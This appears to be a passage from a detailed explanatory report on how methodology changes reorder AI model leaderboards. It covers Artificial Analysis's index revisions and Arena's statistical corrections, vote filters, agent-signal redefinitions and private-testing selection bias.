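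Removing GPQA Diamond can explain little of this. Artificial Analysis dropped it because the best models had saturated it. At a weight of 6%, even a five-point lead for Fable would have added only 0.3 points to its overall score. GDPval-AA is a better candidate. Astra scored about 45 rating points below Sol on it and took only 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45 and Fable's 60.

Fable 5.1's rating on GDPval-AA would show how much the lower weight mattered. In June, its predecessor, Fable 5, led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 287 points on that benchmark, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The index converts GDPval-AA ratings the same way it converts AA-Briefcase ratings, so a lead of that size adds 2.9 index points at a weight of 20% and 1.4 at 10%. If Fable 5.1 led Astra by as much, halving the weight alone closed more than a quarter of the gap.

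### The new harness for Terminal-Bench

When Artificial Analysis moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0, it changed the harness as well as the tasks. It replaced Terminus 2 with mini-SWE-agent, which it described as minimal and model-agnostic. The new edition also has different time limits and better instructions. The announcement gives only one score per model with all these changes combined, so it doesn't show how much of Astra's seven-point lead over Fable came from harder tasks and how much from the new harness.

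Artificial Analysis also ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 with OpenAI's own harness, Codex, for a separate index of coding agents, which gives some evidence of how the harness affects OpenAI's models. Astra scored 56% and Sol 37%, compared with 59% and 40% in the main index, so both scores were about three points lower and the gap between them was the same. However, this comparison doesn't involve Terminus 2 or Fable.

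A harness can matter far more than that. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noted on launch day that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, another benchmark, with a harness that kept its reasoning between requests and 62.7% with the default one. A difference of that size on a test with a weight of 10% would move a composite index by 3.7 points.

### The launch page changed too

Artificial Analysis rewrote its account of Astra's launch. On 3 September, Willison quoted the original, in which Astra scored 61, level with Sol and five points below Fable. The page is now dated 9 September, uses the scores from version 4.3, and opens with Astra tied for first in both of Artificial Analysis's main indices. The page has no note of the revision.

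OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* preserves the original opening, which described Astra as performing about as well as its predecessor at a higher price. Its sentence about token prices matches the current page word for word, which helps confirm that one text was based on the other.

The coding-agent scores changed as well. Astra originally had 67 and Fable 70, but both have 62 on the current page, after the maintainer moved that index to Terminal-Bench 4.0. Someone who follows a link from an article of 3 September will find scores that differ from the article's, with no explanation on the page. The maintainer's methodology page lists the versions and their changes, but a reader would have to know to look there.

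### Was the revision a response to Astra's score?

Artificial Analysis presented both updates as early parts of version 5, which it had been building for months. It wanted realistic tests that were hard to game. It also said it had held back updates to keep the index stable through recent major launches, but that progress was now so fast that the index needed an immediate update.

Artificial Analysis's records support the claim that it planned version 4.2 before Astra's launch. The launch-day page for Astra, which still used version 4.1.1, already included AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA among the tests run outside the index, and it had AA-Briefcase results for 94 models. Nobody could have built and run all of that in the one day between Astra's launch and version 4.2.

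Developers who discussed the update online were more suspicious of the timing. On launch day, the index had rated Astra no better than Sol, which contradicted their experience and other benchmarks. Several concluded that the maintainer had rushed out a revision because the result looked wrong. Some of them agreed that the old ranking was poor but still objected to changing the method after seeing the result.

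Their objection is reasonable even if the maintainer acted in good faith, because an index will drift towards what people already believe if its maintainer revises the method only when a result is surprising. One participant replied that researchers often discover flaws in a method through odd results. Another suggested updating the method on a fixed schedule, so that a maintainer could fix such flaws without choosing when to do it.

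Epoch AI's index partly supports the critics' first point. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. Under that method, Astra was clearly ahead of its predecessor. But Fable led Astra by 167 to 164 on software engineering, so the order of the top two depends on how much weight an index gives software engineering.

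The choice of tests is harder to judge. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, featured results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench and Terminal-Bench-Science, and Artificial Analysis later added a version of each to its index. Developers tend to feature tests on which their models do well, but both organisations may simply have chosen prominent new benchmarks.

Several facts count against the idea that Artificial Analysis designed the revision to lift Astra. The most heavily weighted new test favoured Fable, and Fable still led under version 4.2. Artificial Analysis had also worked with Anthropic to test Fable 5.1 before its release, so a business relationship with OpenAI alone would not explain favouritism.

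Artificial Analysis had held back updates during major launches, but it published this one the day after OpenAI's launch and three days after Anthropic's. It could also have seen Astra's results on at least some of the new tests before deciding which to bring forward. Most likely, the tests were long planned and the September launches influenced when Artificial Analysis introduced them. The public record can't show whether Astra's score in particular prompted the decision.

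### Revisions that changed only the graders

The month before, Artificial Analysis had made a revision that barely changed the rankings. Version 4.1.1, announced on 6 August (Artificial Analysis, 2026), updated τ³-Banking and its grader. It also made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the grader for three other tests, replacing GPT-4o on Humanity's Last Exam, a Qwen model on AA-LCR and a Gemini model on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis chose Luna because it agreed strongly with human judgment.

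Most models moved by less than a point, and Claude Opus 5 stayed first with 63. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 changed the most, gaining 2.7 points. The same gain would have moved its successor, Muse Spark 1.3, past Fable 5 on the September leaderboard, where they scored 48 and 50.

Two smaller updates followed later in September. Version 4.3.1 added newer models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) as judges for the pairwise comparisons in AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA. Version 4.3.2 began fitting the ratings with Crowd-BT, a form of the Bradley-Terry model that also accounts for differences in judge quality. Artificial Analysis reports that this shifted AA-Briefcase ratings but largely preserved their order. Astra and Fable still had 53 points each afterwards.

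### Revisions that replaced the tests

New tests have had larger effects. Before January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shared first place with 73 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 70, according to Aigazine. Version 4.0 then removed three benchmarks, including the exam MMLU-Pro and the mathematics competition AIME 2025, and added harder ones. VentureBeat reported that the top scores fell to 50 or below, with GPT-5.2 first, Opus 4.5 second and Gemini 3 Pro third.

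In June, version 4.1 raised the weight of the agent category from 25% to 34%. It also replaced Terminal-Bench and τ²-Bench with harder editions and dropped IFBench, a saturated test of following instructions. Scores fell unevenly across models, as shown below. The 7 June scores come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), and the 16 June scores come from the maintainer's announcement.

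| Model | 7 June, version 4.0 | 16 June, version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 |

The first two models in the table kept their order and lost about five points each. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 11, so the gap between it and Opus 4.8 grew from four points to ten. Google's smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 55.3 on 7 June and would have overtaken Gemini 3.1 Pro if it had lost fewer than about nine points, but the announcement has no score for Flash.

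The last three models in the table are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. DeepSeek rose from third among them to level with MiniMax, passing MiMo. This reordering is less certain than it appears in the table, because MEO Advisors doesn't state the effort settings behind its scores. The June announcement used DeepSeek's max setting. If the earlier score came from a lower setting, the change would explain part of DeepSeek's gain on MiMo, which was only about four points. By comparison, Astra's scores differ by seven points between its low and max settings.

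### What version 5 did to the order

Version 5 broke the tie between Astra and Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, first with 58 points, followed by Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Fable 5.1 therefore had at most 55. Part of Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 comes from HLE-Diamond, the refined edition of Humanity's Last Exam, where Astra scored 64% and Fable 5.1 scored 60%. The test has a weight of 10%, so this difference adds 0.4 points to the lead.

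The effect on open-weight models was much greater. Under version 4.3, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 44 points, nine behind Astra. Under version 5 it scored 32 and trailed by 25. The gap nearly tripled, but a rank correlation would show no change for this pair because Astra was ahead both times.

The maintainer's own comparison uses a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released its weights. It was 12 points behind Opus 5.5 under version 5, whereas the best open-weight model had been three points behind the leader under version 4.3. Four new or replaced tests account for nearly the whole distance between Kimi and Opus 5.5:

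- Terminal-Bench-Science contributes 3.8 points, from scores of 59% for Opus 5.5 and 34% for Kimi;
- HLE-Diamond contributes 3.1, from 68% and 37%;
- FrontierCode 2.0 contributes at least 2.7, because Opus 5.5 scored 46% and no open-weight model exceeded 28%;
- the harder subset of CritPt contributes 1.6, from 61% and 45%.

Kimi led all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the tests that stayed in the index. An index that gave more weight to command-line work would show a smaller gap. The new tests may be better measures of difficult research and programming, but the wider gap doesn't mean that open-weight models got worse or that their developers slowed down.

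Effort settings also affected scores more under version 5. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest settings were 10 points apart under version 4.3 and 20 points apart under version 5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the gap grew from 20 points to 29. Comparing one model at maximum effort with another at a lower setting could now produce a larger gap than the one between the leading companies.

In November, version 5.0.1 improved the grading of CritPt, and the maintainer regraded every model on it. Opus 5.5 had 59 points by 17 November, one more than in October, possibly because of the regrading. Astra still had 57 but was no longer near first place, this time because newer models had overtaken it. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model at 65, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above the original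 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60.

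## How have statistical corrections changed Arena's rankings?

The largest documented reordering on Arena came from style control, which corrects for the length and formatting of answers. When LMSYS, the research group that started the leaderboard, first applied it in 2024, one model fell from 6th place to 18th even though no votes had changed. The earlier switch from Elo to the Bradley-Terry model and a repair of the vote data in January 2026 barely changed the ranking. The effects of other corrections are harder to determine because Arena usually reports how many votes a correction affects, not how far models move.

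### From Elo to Bradley-Terry

Arena's first ranking, in May 2023, had the open model Vicuna-13B in the lead with 1,169 points, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The ratings came from online Elo, which updates both models after every vote:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the chance of winning that the current ratings imply. K scales each rating change. Arena used a K of 4, as realcwl notes in *You dont know LMSYS*, so a win over an equally rated model added two points.

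Each update starts from the current ratings, so the order of the votes matters. For example, a model might win 100 contests and lose 100, always against opponents rated at its own starting level. If the wins come first, it finishes about 65 points below where it started, because a loss lowers a high rating more than a low one. If the losses come first, it finishes about 65 points above. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces a demonstration in which replaying Arena's real votes in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially.

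Online Elo also gives recent votes more weight than older ones. With a K of 4 and evenly matched opponents, a vote's influence on a model's rating halves after about 120 more contests. OpenAI's GPT-4-0613 had 11,944 votes by December 2023, and the last 500 of them would have carried about 94% of the weight. This makes sense in chess, where players improve or decline, but it wastes data for models that don't change.

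LMSYS first worked around online Elo's sensitivity to vote order by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and combining the resulting ratings into a stable score. But it also used those shuffles to calculate confidence intervals, which came out too wide because they included the noise of online Elo. LMSYS announced its move to the Bradley-Terry model in a December update, *Chatbot Arena* (2023).

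The order of the votes does not affect a Bradley-Terry fit, because the fit multiplies together the probabilities of the individual results, and a product is the same in any order. The fit depends only on how many times each model beat each of the others, with a tie counting as half a win and half a loss. The 100 wins and 100 losses in the example would put the model level with its opponents whether the wins or the losses came first.

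LMSYS reported that the rankings were "almost the same" under both methods, which is expected because the shuffling had already removed most of the effect of order. The main gain was in the confidence intervals, which narrowed for models with many votes and stayed wide for new ones.

The switch to a Bradley-Terry fit, which assumes that a model never changes, led LMSYS to stop combining different versions of the same commercial model. The March version of GPT-4 scored 1,201 points and the June version 1,152, a gap that implies the March version would win 57% of their contests. Users might really have preferred the older version, but LMSYS also suggested that Arena's users or their prompts had changed since the summer, or that the comparison was unfair because the March version had not been compared with the models added after July.

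Those two explanations show a drawback of ignoring the order of votes. If voters become harder to please over time, the fitted scores shift as if the models had changed. LMSYS put the March version back on the site to check, and it was still performing well after 1,000 new votes.

### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control to explain why OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini ranked very high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. LMSYS suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers.

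The correction adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(-(a − b + γ1·z1 + γ2·z2 + γ3·z3 + γ4·z4)))

As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. The z terms describe how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists, and the γ coefficients describe how much each difference affects the vote. LMSYS measures length in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates each difference as a proportion:

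z = (A's count − B's count)/(A's count + B's count)

On this measure, a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalises each feature so that the coefficients are comparable. One unit of a normalised feature is usually one standard deviation, a typical difference between two answers.

The software estimates the models' strengths and the coefficients together. It can separate them because the same two models are compared many times with answers of different lengths. If model A beats model B more often when A's answer is longer, the fit attributes the extra wins to length rather than to A's strength.

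LMSYS fitted the model with all four features, with length alone and with formatting alone:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Length has the largest effect. Its coefficient of 0.249 means that when two models are equal, an answer one unit longer than its rival wins 56% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 43 Arena points. One more unit of bold text is worth about three points. The coefficient for lists more than triples when the fit leaves out length, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient then includes part of the effect of length.

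A correction of this size can reverse the order of two models. Suppose A wins 55% of its contests with B, and A's answers are consistently one unit longer but otherwise formatted alike. Without style control, A leads by 0.20 in strength, or 35 points. Style control attributes 0.249 to A's extra length, which puts A about 8 points behind B.

### Which models moved in 2024

Five models shared sixth place on the overall leaderboard before the correction. Afterwards they ranged from 4th to 18th. The table shows their ranks and those of Claude 3 Opus, which rose six places.

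| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | All four features | Hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 → 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

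LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change and it gained only one place on hard prompts. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell by much more than Llama rose.

Claude 3 Opus rose eight places when LMSYS corrected only for formatting, but two when it corrected only for length. Opus's answers probably had little formatting but were not especially short. It rose less when LMSYS corrected for all four length and formatting features than for formatting alone, because the formatting coefficients shrink when the statistical model also includes length. The choice of features can therefore affect a model's rank as much as the decision to correct for style.

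Most of the reordering involved three models. Style control reversed the displayed order of 25 of the 190 possible pairs among the 20 models in LMSYS's overall table. Nineteen of those reversals involved Grok-2-mini, GPT-4o-mini or an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell from 11th to 18th. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o stayed first.

### When style control became the default

Arena first offered style control as an option alongside the ordinary ranking. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face from spring 2025 has separate columns for the two ranks. Arena made style control the default between then and 26 August 2025, when it announced an exception for its Search leaderboard, which ranks models that search the web. The change probably came before mid-July, because Arena's changelog starts then and has no entry for it. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-controlled ranking as the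 default view in October 2026.

The spring copy gives some idea of how making style control the default affected the rankings. Without style control, Grok-3-Preview, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and ChatGPT-4o-latest both ranked second, with 1,404 and 1,406 points. With it, ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed second and Grok fell to fifth.

Both columns use the same votes, so the difference between them comes from the correction alone. Comparing the last leaderboard before the switch with the first one after it would be less reliable, because new votes and models would have been added in between. Arena's public dataset of its full history of published leaderboards would allow that before-and-after comparison for the whole table.

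### Is style a bias?

Style control, which adjusts scores for length and formatting, suits a ranking meant to show which model reasons better or knows more. A ranking meant to predict which answer people will prefer should still count length and formatting, because they affect that preference.

One argument for the correction is that style is easy to change. A developer can train a model to write longer answers with more headings without making it more capable, and a user who dislikes the result can ask for something shorter. A leaderboard that rewards length encourages developers to make answers longer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also includes style control in the method for a rival leaderboard.

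The main argument against style control is that longer answers often have more substance. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that sets out its steps is longer and may also be better. The regression can't distinguish the effect of the steps on votes from the effect of the length. If voters liked the steps, style control takes away credit that the model earned. LMSYS planned randomised trials to separate the two effects. Researchers could, for example, show voters the same answer with and without formatting, though it is harder to change an answer's length without changing its content.

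Arena also has no obvious point at which to stop correcting. LMSYS conceded that what counts as a confounder, a factor that distorts the comparison, is partly a matter of interpretation. In 2025, Arena introduced "sentiment control" after noticing that newer models wrote more emotionally. Warmth may win votes without improving an answer, but someone asking for personal advice may want it.

The same correction doesn't suit every use. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it returned the Search leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry model, without a style correction, while it studied the difference. A person searching the web may need a long answer with a list of sources.

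By July 2026, Arena had announced a factuality ranking. It wrote that rewarding style is not wrong in itself, but that it worried more about stylish answers hiding errors. To measure those errors directly, Arena uses software that extracts the claims that can be checked on the web and estimates the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins a second contest, separate from the human vote. When Arena fits the combined ranking, it gives these contests 25% of the weight by default and human votes the rest.

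As this correction gives more weight to factuality, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models gain or hold their scores, while Claude and Gemini models lose or hold theirs. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall heavily. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between factuality and human preference, so voters evidently miss many errors or care more about other things.

Factuality scoring is better justified than style control because it penalises false claims but not long, accurate answers. However, it relies on AI systems to judge what is true and covers only claims they can check. Arena offers it as an optional view, so the default ranking still uses style control.

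### Filtering the votes

In July 2025, Arena strengthened two vote filters. The first treats the most frequent 0.5% of prompts as over-represented and keeps only a limited number of conversations for each. The second uses an AI classifier to detect attempts to identify a model, such as asking "What is your name?", because a voter who knows which company made an answer is no longer comparing anonymous answers.

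Arena published no before-and-after ranking for either filter, but a hypothetical example illustrates the possible effect. Suppose a model wins half of its votes overall but 60% of the votes that a filter removes. If the filter removes 10% of the model's votes, about the overall share for repeated prompts, the model wins 48.9% of the remaining votes and its score falls by about 8 points. If the filter removes 4%, the upper limit for identity leaks, the score falls by about 3 points.

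An eight-point drop would have moved the model in 32nd place in mid-November 2026 below the one in 50th. Few models are likely to do so much better on common prompts than on others that they would drop this far, but a model that its developer had tuned to common prompts might.

Changes in the site's audience led to more filters. In late summer 2025, Google's image model "nano-banana" brought a rush of people who wanted pictures. Some requested them from models that could only reply in text, and their votes were poor evidence of how well those models write or interpret images. Arena removed these requests from the vision leaderboard on 2 September and from the text leaderboard on 8 September. On 17 September, it added the filter for users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, whose choices it considered arbitrary. Random votes pull every model's win rate towards 50%, so removing them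 should mostly spread the scores out without changing the order.

In January 2026, Arena finished repairing its whole data pipeline. Until then, it had not applied its filters for identity leaks and data quality consistently to all votes, and the image and video leaderboards had no filter for duplicates. Arena reported "minimal adjustments in leaderboard rankings" and said scores could change more for models and leaderboards with few votes, but it gave no figures. The result still suggests that the inconsistencies had affected most models about equally.

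### Reweighting the contests

Arena also changed how much each contest counts. Popular and long-established models appear in far more contests than new or withdrawn ones. Since 23 July 2025, Arena has used a new scheme that gives less weight to more common kinds of contest.

The weights affect the order because the Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a single strength, which cannot capture every matchup. If Bradley-Terry described voters perfectly, the weights would affect only the precision of the scores. Suppose other votes show that models B and C are equally strong, but model A beats B 60% of the time and C only 40% of the time. If A has faced B 900 times and C 100 times, it has won 58% of those contests, and an unweighted fit puts it about 56 points above both. Giving the two matchups equal weight gives all three models the same score.

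The University of Michigan study provides some support for the change. The researchers fitted several rating systems to part of a set of votes and tested them on the rest. They report that Bradley-Terry could be accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, tended to give the most consistent results, especially when the numbers were uneven.

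Reweighting makes the scores less precise because it relies heavily on the rarer contests. In the example, the 1,000 weighted votes are as informative as 360 equally weighted ones, and A's confidence interval is about two thirds wider. Arena reported wider intervals and more ties, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model, such as vision. At the time, it still displayed the best rank that a model's interval allowed, so a model could rise in the table only because its score had become less certain.

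LMArena's public ranking code includes the reweighting, so anyone can fit the released votes with and without the weights and see how many places each model moves.

### Votes from direct chats

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from one-model ("direct") chats that it had converted into contests, and these votes introduced new biases. Arena had been converting 10% of direct chats since March, choosing two models at random each time, and it planned to add the earlier votes gradually.

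Arena found that voters in these contests were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena didn't give a cause for the second bias, but voters may have preferred a consistent style, since models from one company often write in a similar way.

If Arena assigns sides at random, the advantage of the left-hand position should roughly cancel out over many votes. The company advantage would remain because users choose the model in a direct chat, so the earlier turns come more often from companies whose models are already popular. Without a correction, those companies would have gained points simply because people were already using their products.

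Arena corrected both biases as it had corrected for style, by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. One term accounts for the left side's advantage in direct-chat contests. The other applies when a model comes from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. These corrections are easier to defend than style control because nobody wants a ranking to reward a model for appearing on the left.

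Arena discards a contest converted from a direct chat if the user skips the vote, so every converted contest that counts has a winner. In ordinary contests, LMSYS's original rule counts a tie as half a win for each model. If model A wins 45% of its contests against model B, loses 35% and ties 20%, counting the ties gives A a win rate of 55% and a rating lead of 35 points. Leaving them out raises these to 56% and 44 points. A still ranks above B, but a model that collected most of its votes from direct chats could end up with a slightly exaggerated lead or deficit against other models.

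### New definitions for agents

Agent Arena uses no head-to-head votes, so its rankings depend more directly on how Arena defines success. It assigns each session to a randomly chosen model and records several signals of how well the work went. Arena started with five in June 2026:

- whether the user marked the task as a success;
- whether the user's praise outnumbered complaints;
- Steerability, or how well the model responded to corrections;
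- Bash recovery, or how quickly it recovered from a failed command (Bash is a program for typing commands to a computer);
- whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

For each signal, Arena compared a model's average result with the average across all models, then gave the five comparisons equal weight. It also deliberately made the order in which data arrived matter again, by giving recent sessions more weight than old ones.

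Arena redefined Steerability on 30 September. The old score covered only what a model did after a user corrected it. Suppose users correct model X on 20 of 100 turns, and it fixes 16 of those mistakes. They correct model Y on 4 of 100 turns, and it fixes 3. X would have led under the old score, by 80% to 75%. The new score covers every turn that Arena can judge, so Y also gets credit for the 96 turns that needed no correction. Repeated corrections count more heavily against a model than single ones.

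Bash recovery had the same flaw, and on 12 October Arena replaced it with Bash Reliability, which measures failures per command. Under the old measure, a model that failed 20 times in 100 commands but always succeeded on the next attempt scored better than one that failed three times in a row and never again. The second model now scores better because its failure rate is 3% rather than 20%. The old measure also counted any successful command after a failure as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the original problem. An AI judge now decides which failures were the model's fault.

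Both revisions help models that make few mistakes. Arena noted that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections than others and that the old Steerability score did not reflect this advantage. The new definitions therefore probably moved recent models up. They also better measure what users want, since most people would rather have an agent that avoids mistakes than one that is good at fixing them.

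After changing the Bash measure, Arena wrote that "many models have shifted", but the changelog doesn't list them. The scores it published before and after the changes are little help in identifying them, because the two sets have no models in common. On 13 August, Arena (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a net improvement of 12.19% over the average model and GPT-5.6 Sol 10.86%. Its autumn selection, which includes only models released since then, has Claude Opus 5.5 at 20.35% and GPT-6 Astra at 15.15%.

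Even for a model that appears in both tables, a change in score would not show the effect of the new definitions alone, because every score is relative to the average and strong new entrants lower everyone else's. The June formula subtracts the same average from every model's score, however, so new entrants alone should not change the order of the older models. Applying the old and new definitions to the same sessions would isolate the effect of the definitions. Arena promised to publish recalculated scores for past dates, which would come close to that.

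Arena changed the index again in November. Its help page of 18 November lists four equally weighted signals and no longer includes the one for nonexistent tools, so the two redefined signals went from 40% of the index to 50%. The page describes Bash Reliability in one place by the errors an agent causes, but in another by the old measure, the number of retries the agent needs.

The current scores show how much the choice of signals matters. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, ranks 69 models on coding sessions and lists their ranks for Task Completion, the new name for the signal based on users' approval.

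| Model | Coding Index | Rank | Task Completion | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1,487 | 1 | 1,338 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 1,329 | 3 | 1,346 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh) | 1,327 | 4 | 1,303 | 4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 1,313 | 6 | 1,277 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 1,279 | 8 | 1,298 | 5 |

Fable 5.2 leads Sonnet 5.5 by 158 points in the index but trails it by 8 on Task Completion. If the index is a plain average of the four signals on this scale, Fable must lead by an average of about 213 points on the other three, two of which Arena redefined. Those three signals are also the only reason GPT-6.2 Astra ranks above its predecessor.

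Under the same assumption, each signal contributes a quarter of the index. A new definition would have to change the gap between the two Astra models by more than 136 points on one signal to reverse their order. Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon are two points apart, so a change of more than eight points would be enough.

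## Does it matter which models are tested, and how often?

The choice of models to test can change Arena's rankings even when every vote is honest and the formula is sound. Private testing has the clearest effect. A developer that tests 27 equally good versions of a model, collects 3,000 votes on each and publishes only the highest-scoring one can expect to gain about 13 points by luck, which is enough to pass many models where scores are close together.

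### Private testing before Llama 4

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and publishes scores only for models that become public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice in an audit of 243 public models from 42 developers, using records of about two million contests. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks. They started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was getting few votes.

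Arena's public data leaves out private contests, so the researchers collected their own. From January to March 2025, they ran a script that visited the site and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. In 5,864 contests, they found 10 private variants from Google, 7 from Amazon and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. They found 16 more from Meta in a smaller sample from the vision leaderboard. They found none from academic laboratories.

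The counts are approximate. Models can be wrong about who made them, and some of Arena's own experimental models answered that they were ChatGPT. The researchers couldn't identify 14 other models. The timing may also exaggerate how much more Meta tests than its rivals, since few of them had a launch as large as Meta's in those months.

### Why the best of several equal models scores too high

Suppose two identical variants of a model both have a true score of 1,200, but chance variation in the votes gives each of them either 1,190 or 1,210 with equal probability. Both score 1,190 a quarter of the time. Otherwise at least one scores 1,210, so a developer that publishes the higher score averages 1,205. With five variants, all of them score 1,190 only one time in 32, and the average published score is about 1,209.

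Real scores vary more smoothly, along a bell curve. A formula from Singh and colleagues gives a score a standard error of about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, and about 11 points after 1,000. The table shows how far the best score would exceed a typical variant's true score, averaged over many simulated rounds. In the last column, the variants also differ in true strength, with an assumed standard deviation of 20 points.

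| Variants tested | Identical, 1,000 votes each | Identical, 3,000 votes each | Different, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 13 | 7 | 24 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 32 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 42 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 47 |

The first few variants bring most of the gain. Ten identical variants gain 10 points, and another 17 add only three more.

When the variants really differ, most of the gain is real. With 27 variants, the published model scores 42 points above a typical one, and about 38 of those points reflect a true advantage with Arena's voters. More votes would remove the other four points.

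Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 17-point gap between the identical copies could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error on the difference was about 30 points. The 38-point gap between the different versions was slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34 points, so chance is a less likely explanation.

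### Which models get the votes

Arena also decides how often each model appears. In the researchers' sample, a Google test model took part in 52 of 152 contests (about 34%) on one day, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took part in 34 of 100 on another. The highest daily rate for a model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%, the same rate each model would have had if Arena had sampled 60 models equally.

Daily samples this small are noisy, and a company with many models on the site is more likely to have one with an unusually high rate. But chance can't explain a tenfold difference. Arena's rules favoured new models, which explains some of the difference, but Reka's model was also a new test model.

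Extra votes narrow the confidence interval around a model's score but don't raise its expected score, so the main benefit to the developer is data. A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every request that Arena's users send to the model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

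The data could help a developer prepare for future votes because users repeat requests. Of the requests that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge to compare models' answers to 500 difficult Arena requests. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, respectively.

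Scores on the exam MMLU stayed between 64% and 67%, which the researchers took as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. This is weak evidence, because a short round of training on conversations would probably add little exam knowledge in any case. The Arena data may also have been better general training for chat than the data it replaced.

### What happens when models leave

Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost no contests between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired, so most of the 205 had disappeared without notice. Open models were affected modestly more than proprietary ones, a difference the researchers emphasised. About 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones had largely stopped appearing, compared with 80% of proprietary models.

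A removal can distort the scores of the models that remain if users' requests change afterwards, because a Bradley-Terry fit treats old and new contests alike. Singh and colleagues simulated four models, A to D, over 2,000 contests. The first 1,000 were mostly on one kind of task and the rest were mostly on another. D's results depended heavily on the task:

| Opponent | Opponent's win rate against D, first task | Opponent's win rate against D, second task |
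|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% |
| B | 90% | 20% |
| C | 70% | 10% |

If D stays, it beats B and C in most of the later contests and loses to A. If D leaves halfway through, B and C keep their early wins over it and avoid the later losses, while A has fewer chances to beat it. In the simulation, removing D lowered A and D in the ranking and raised B and C.

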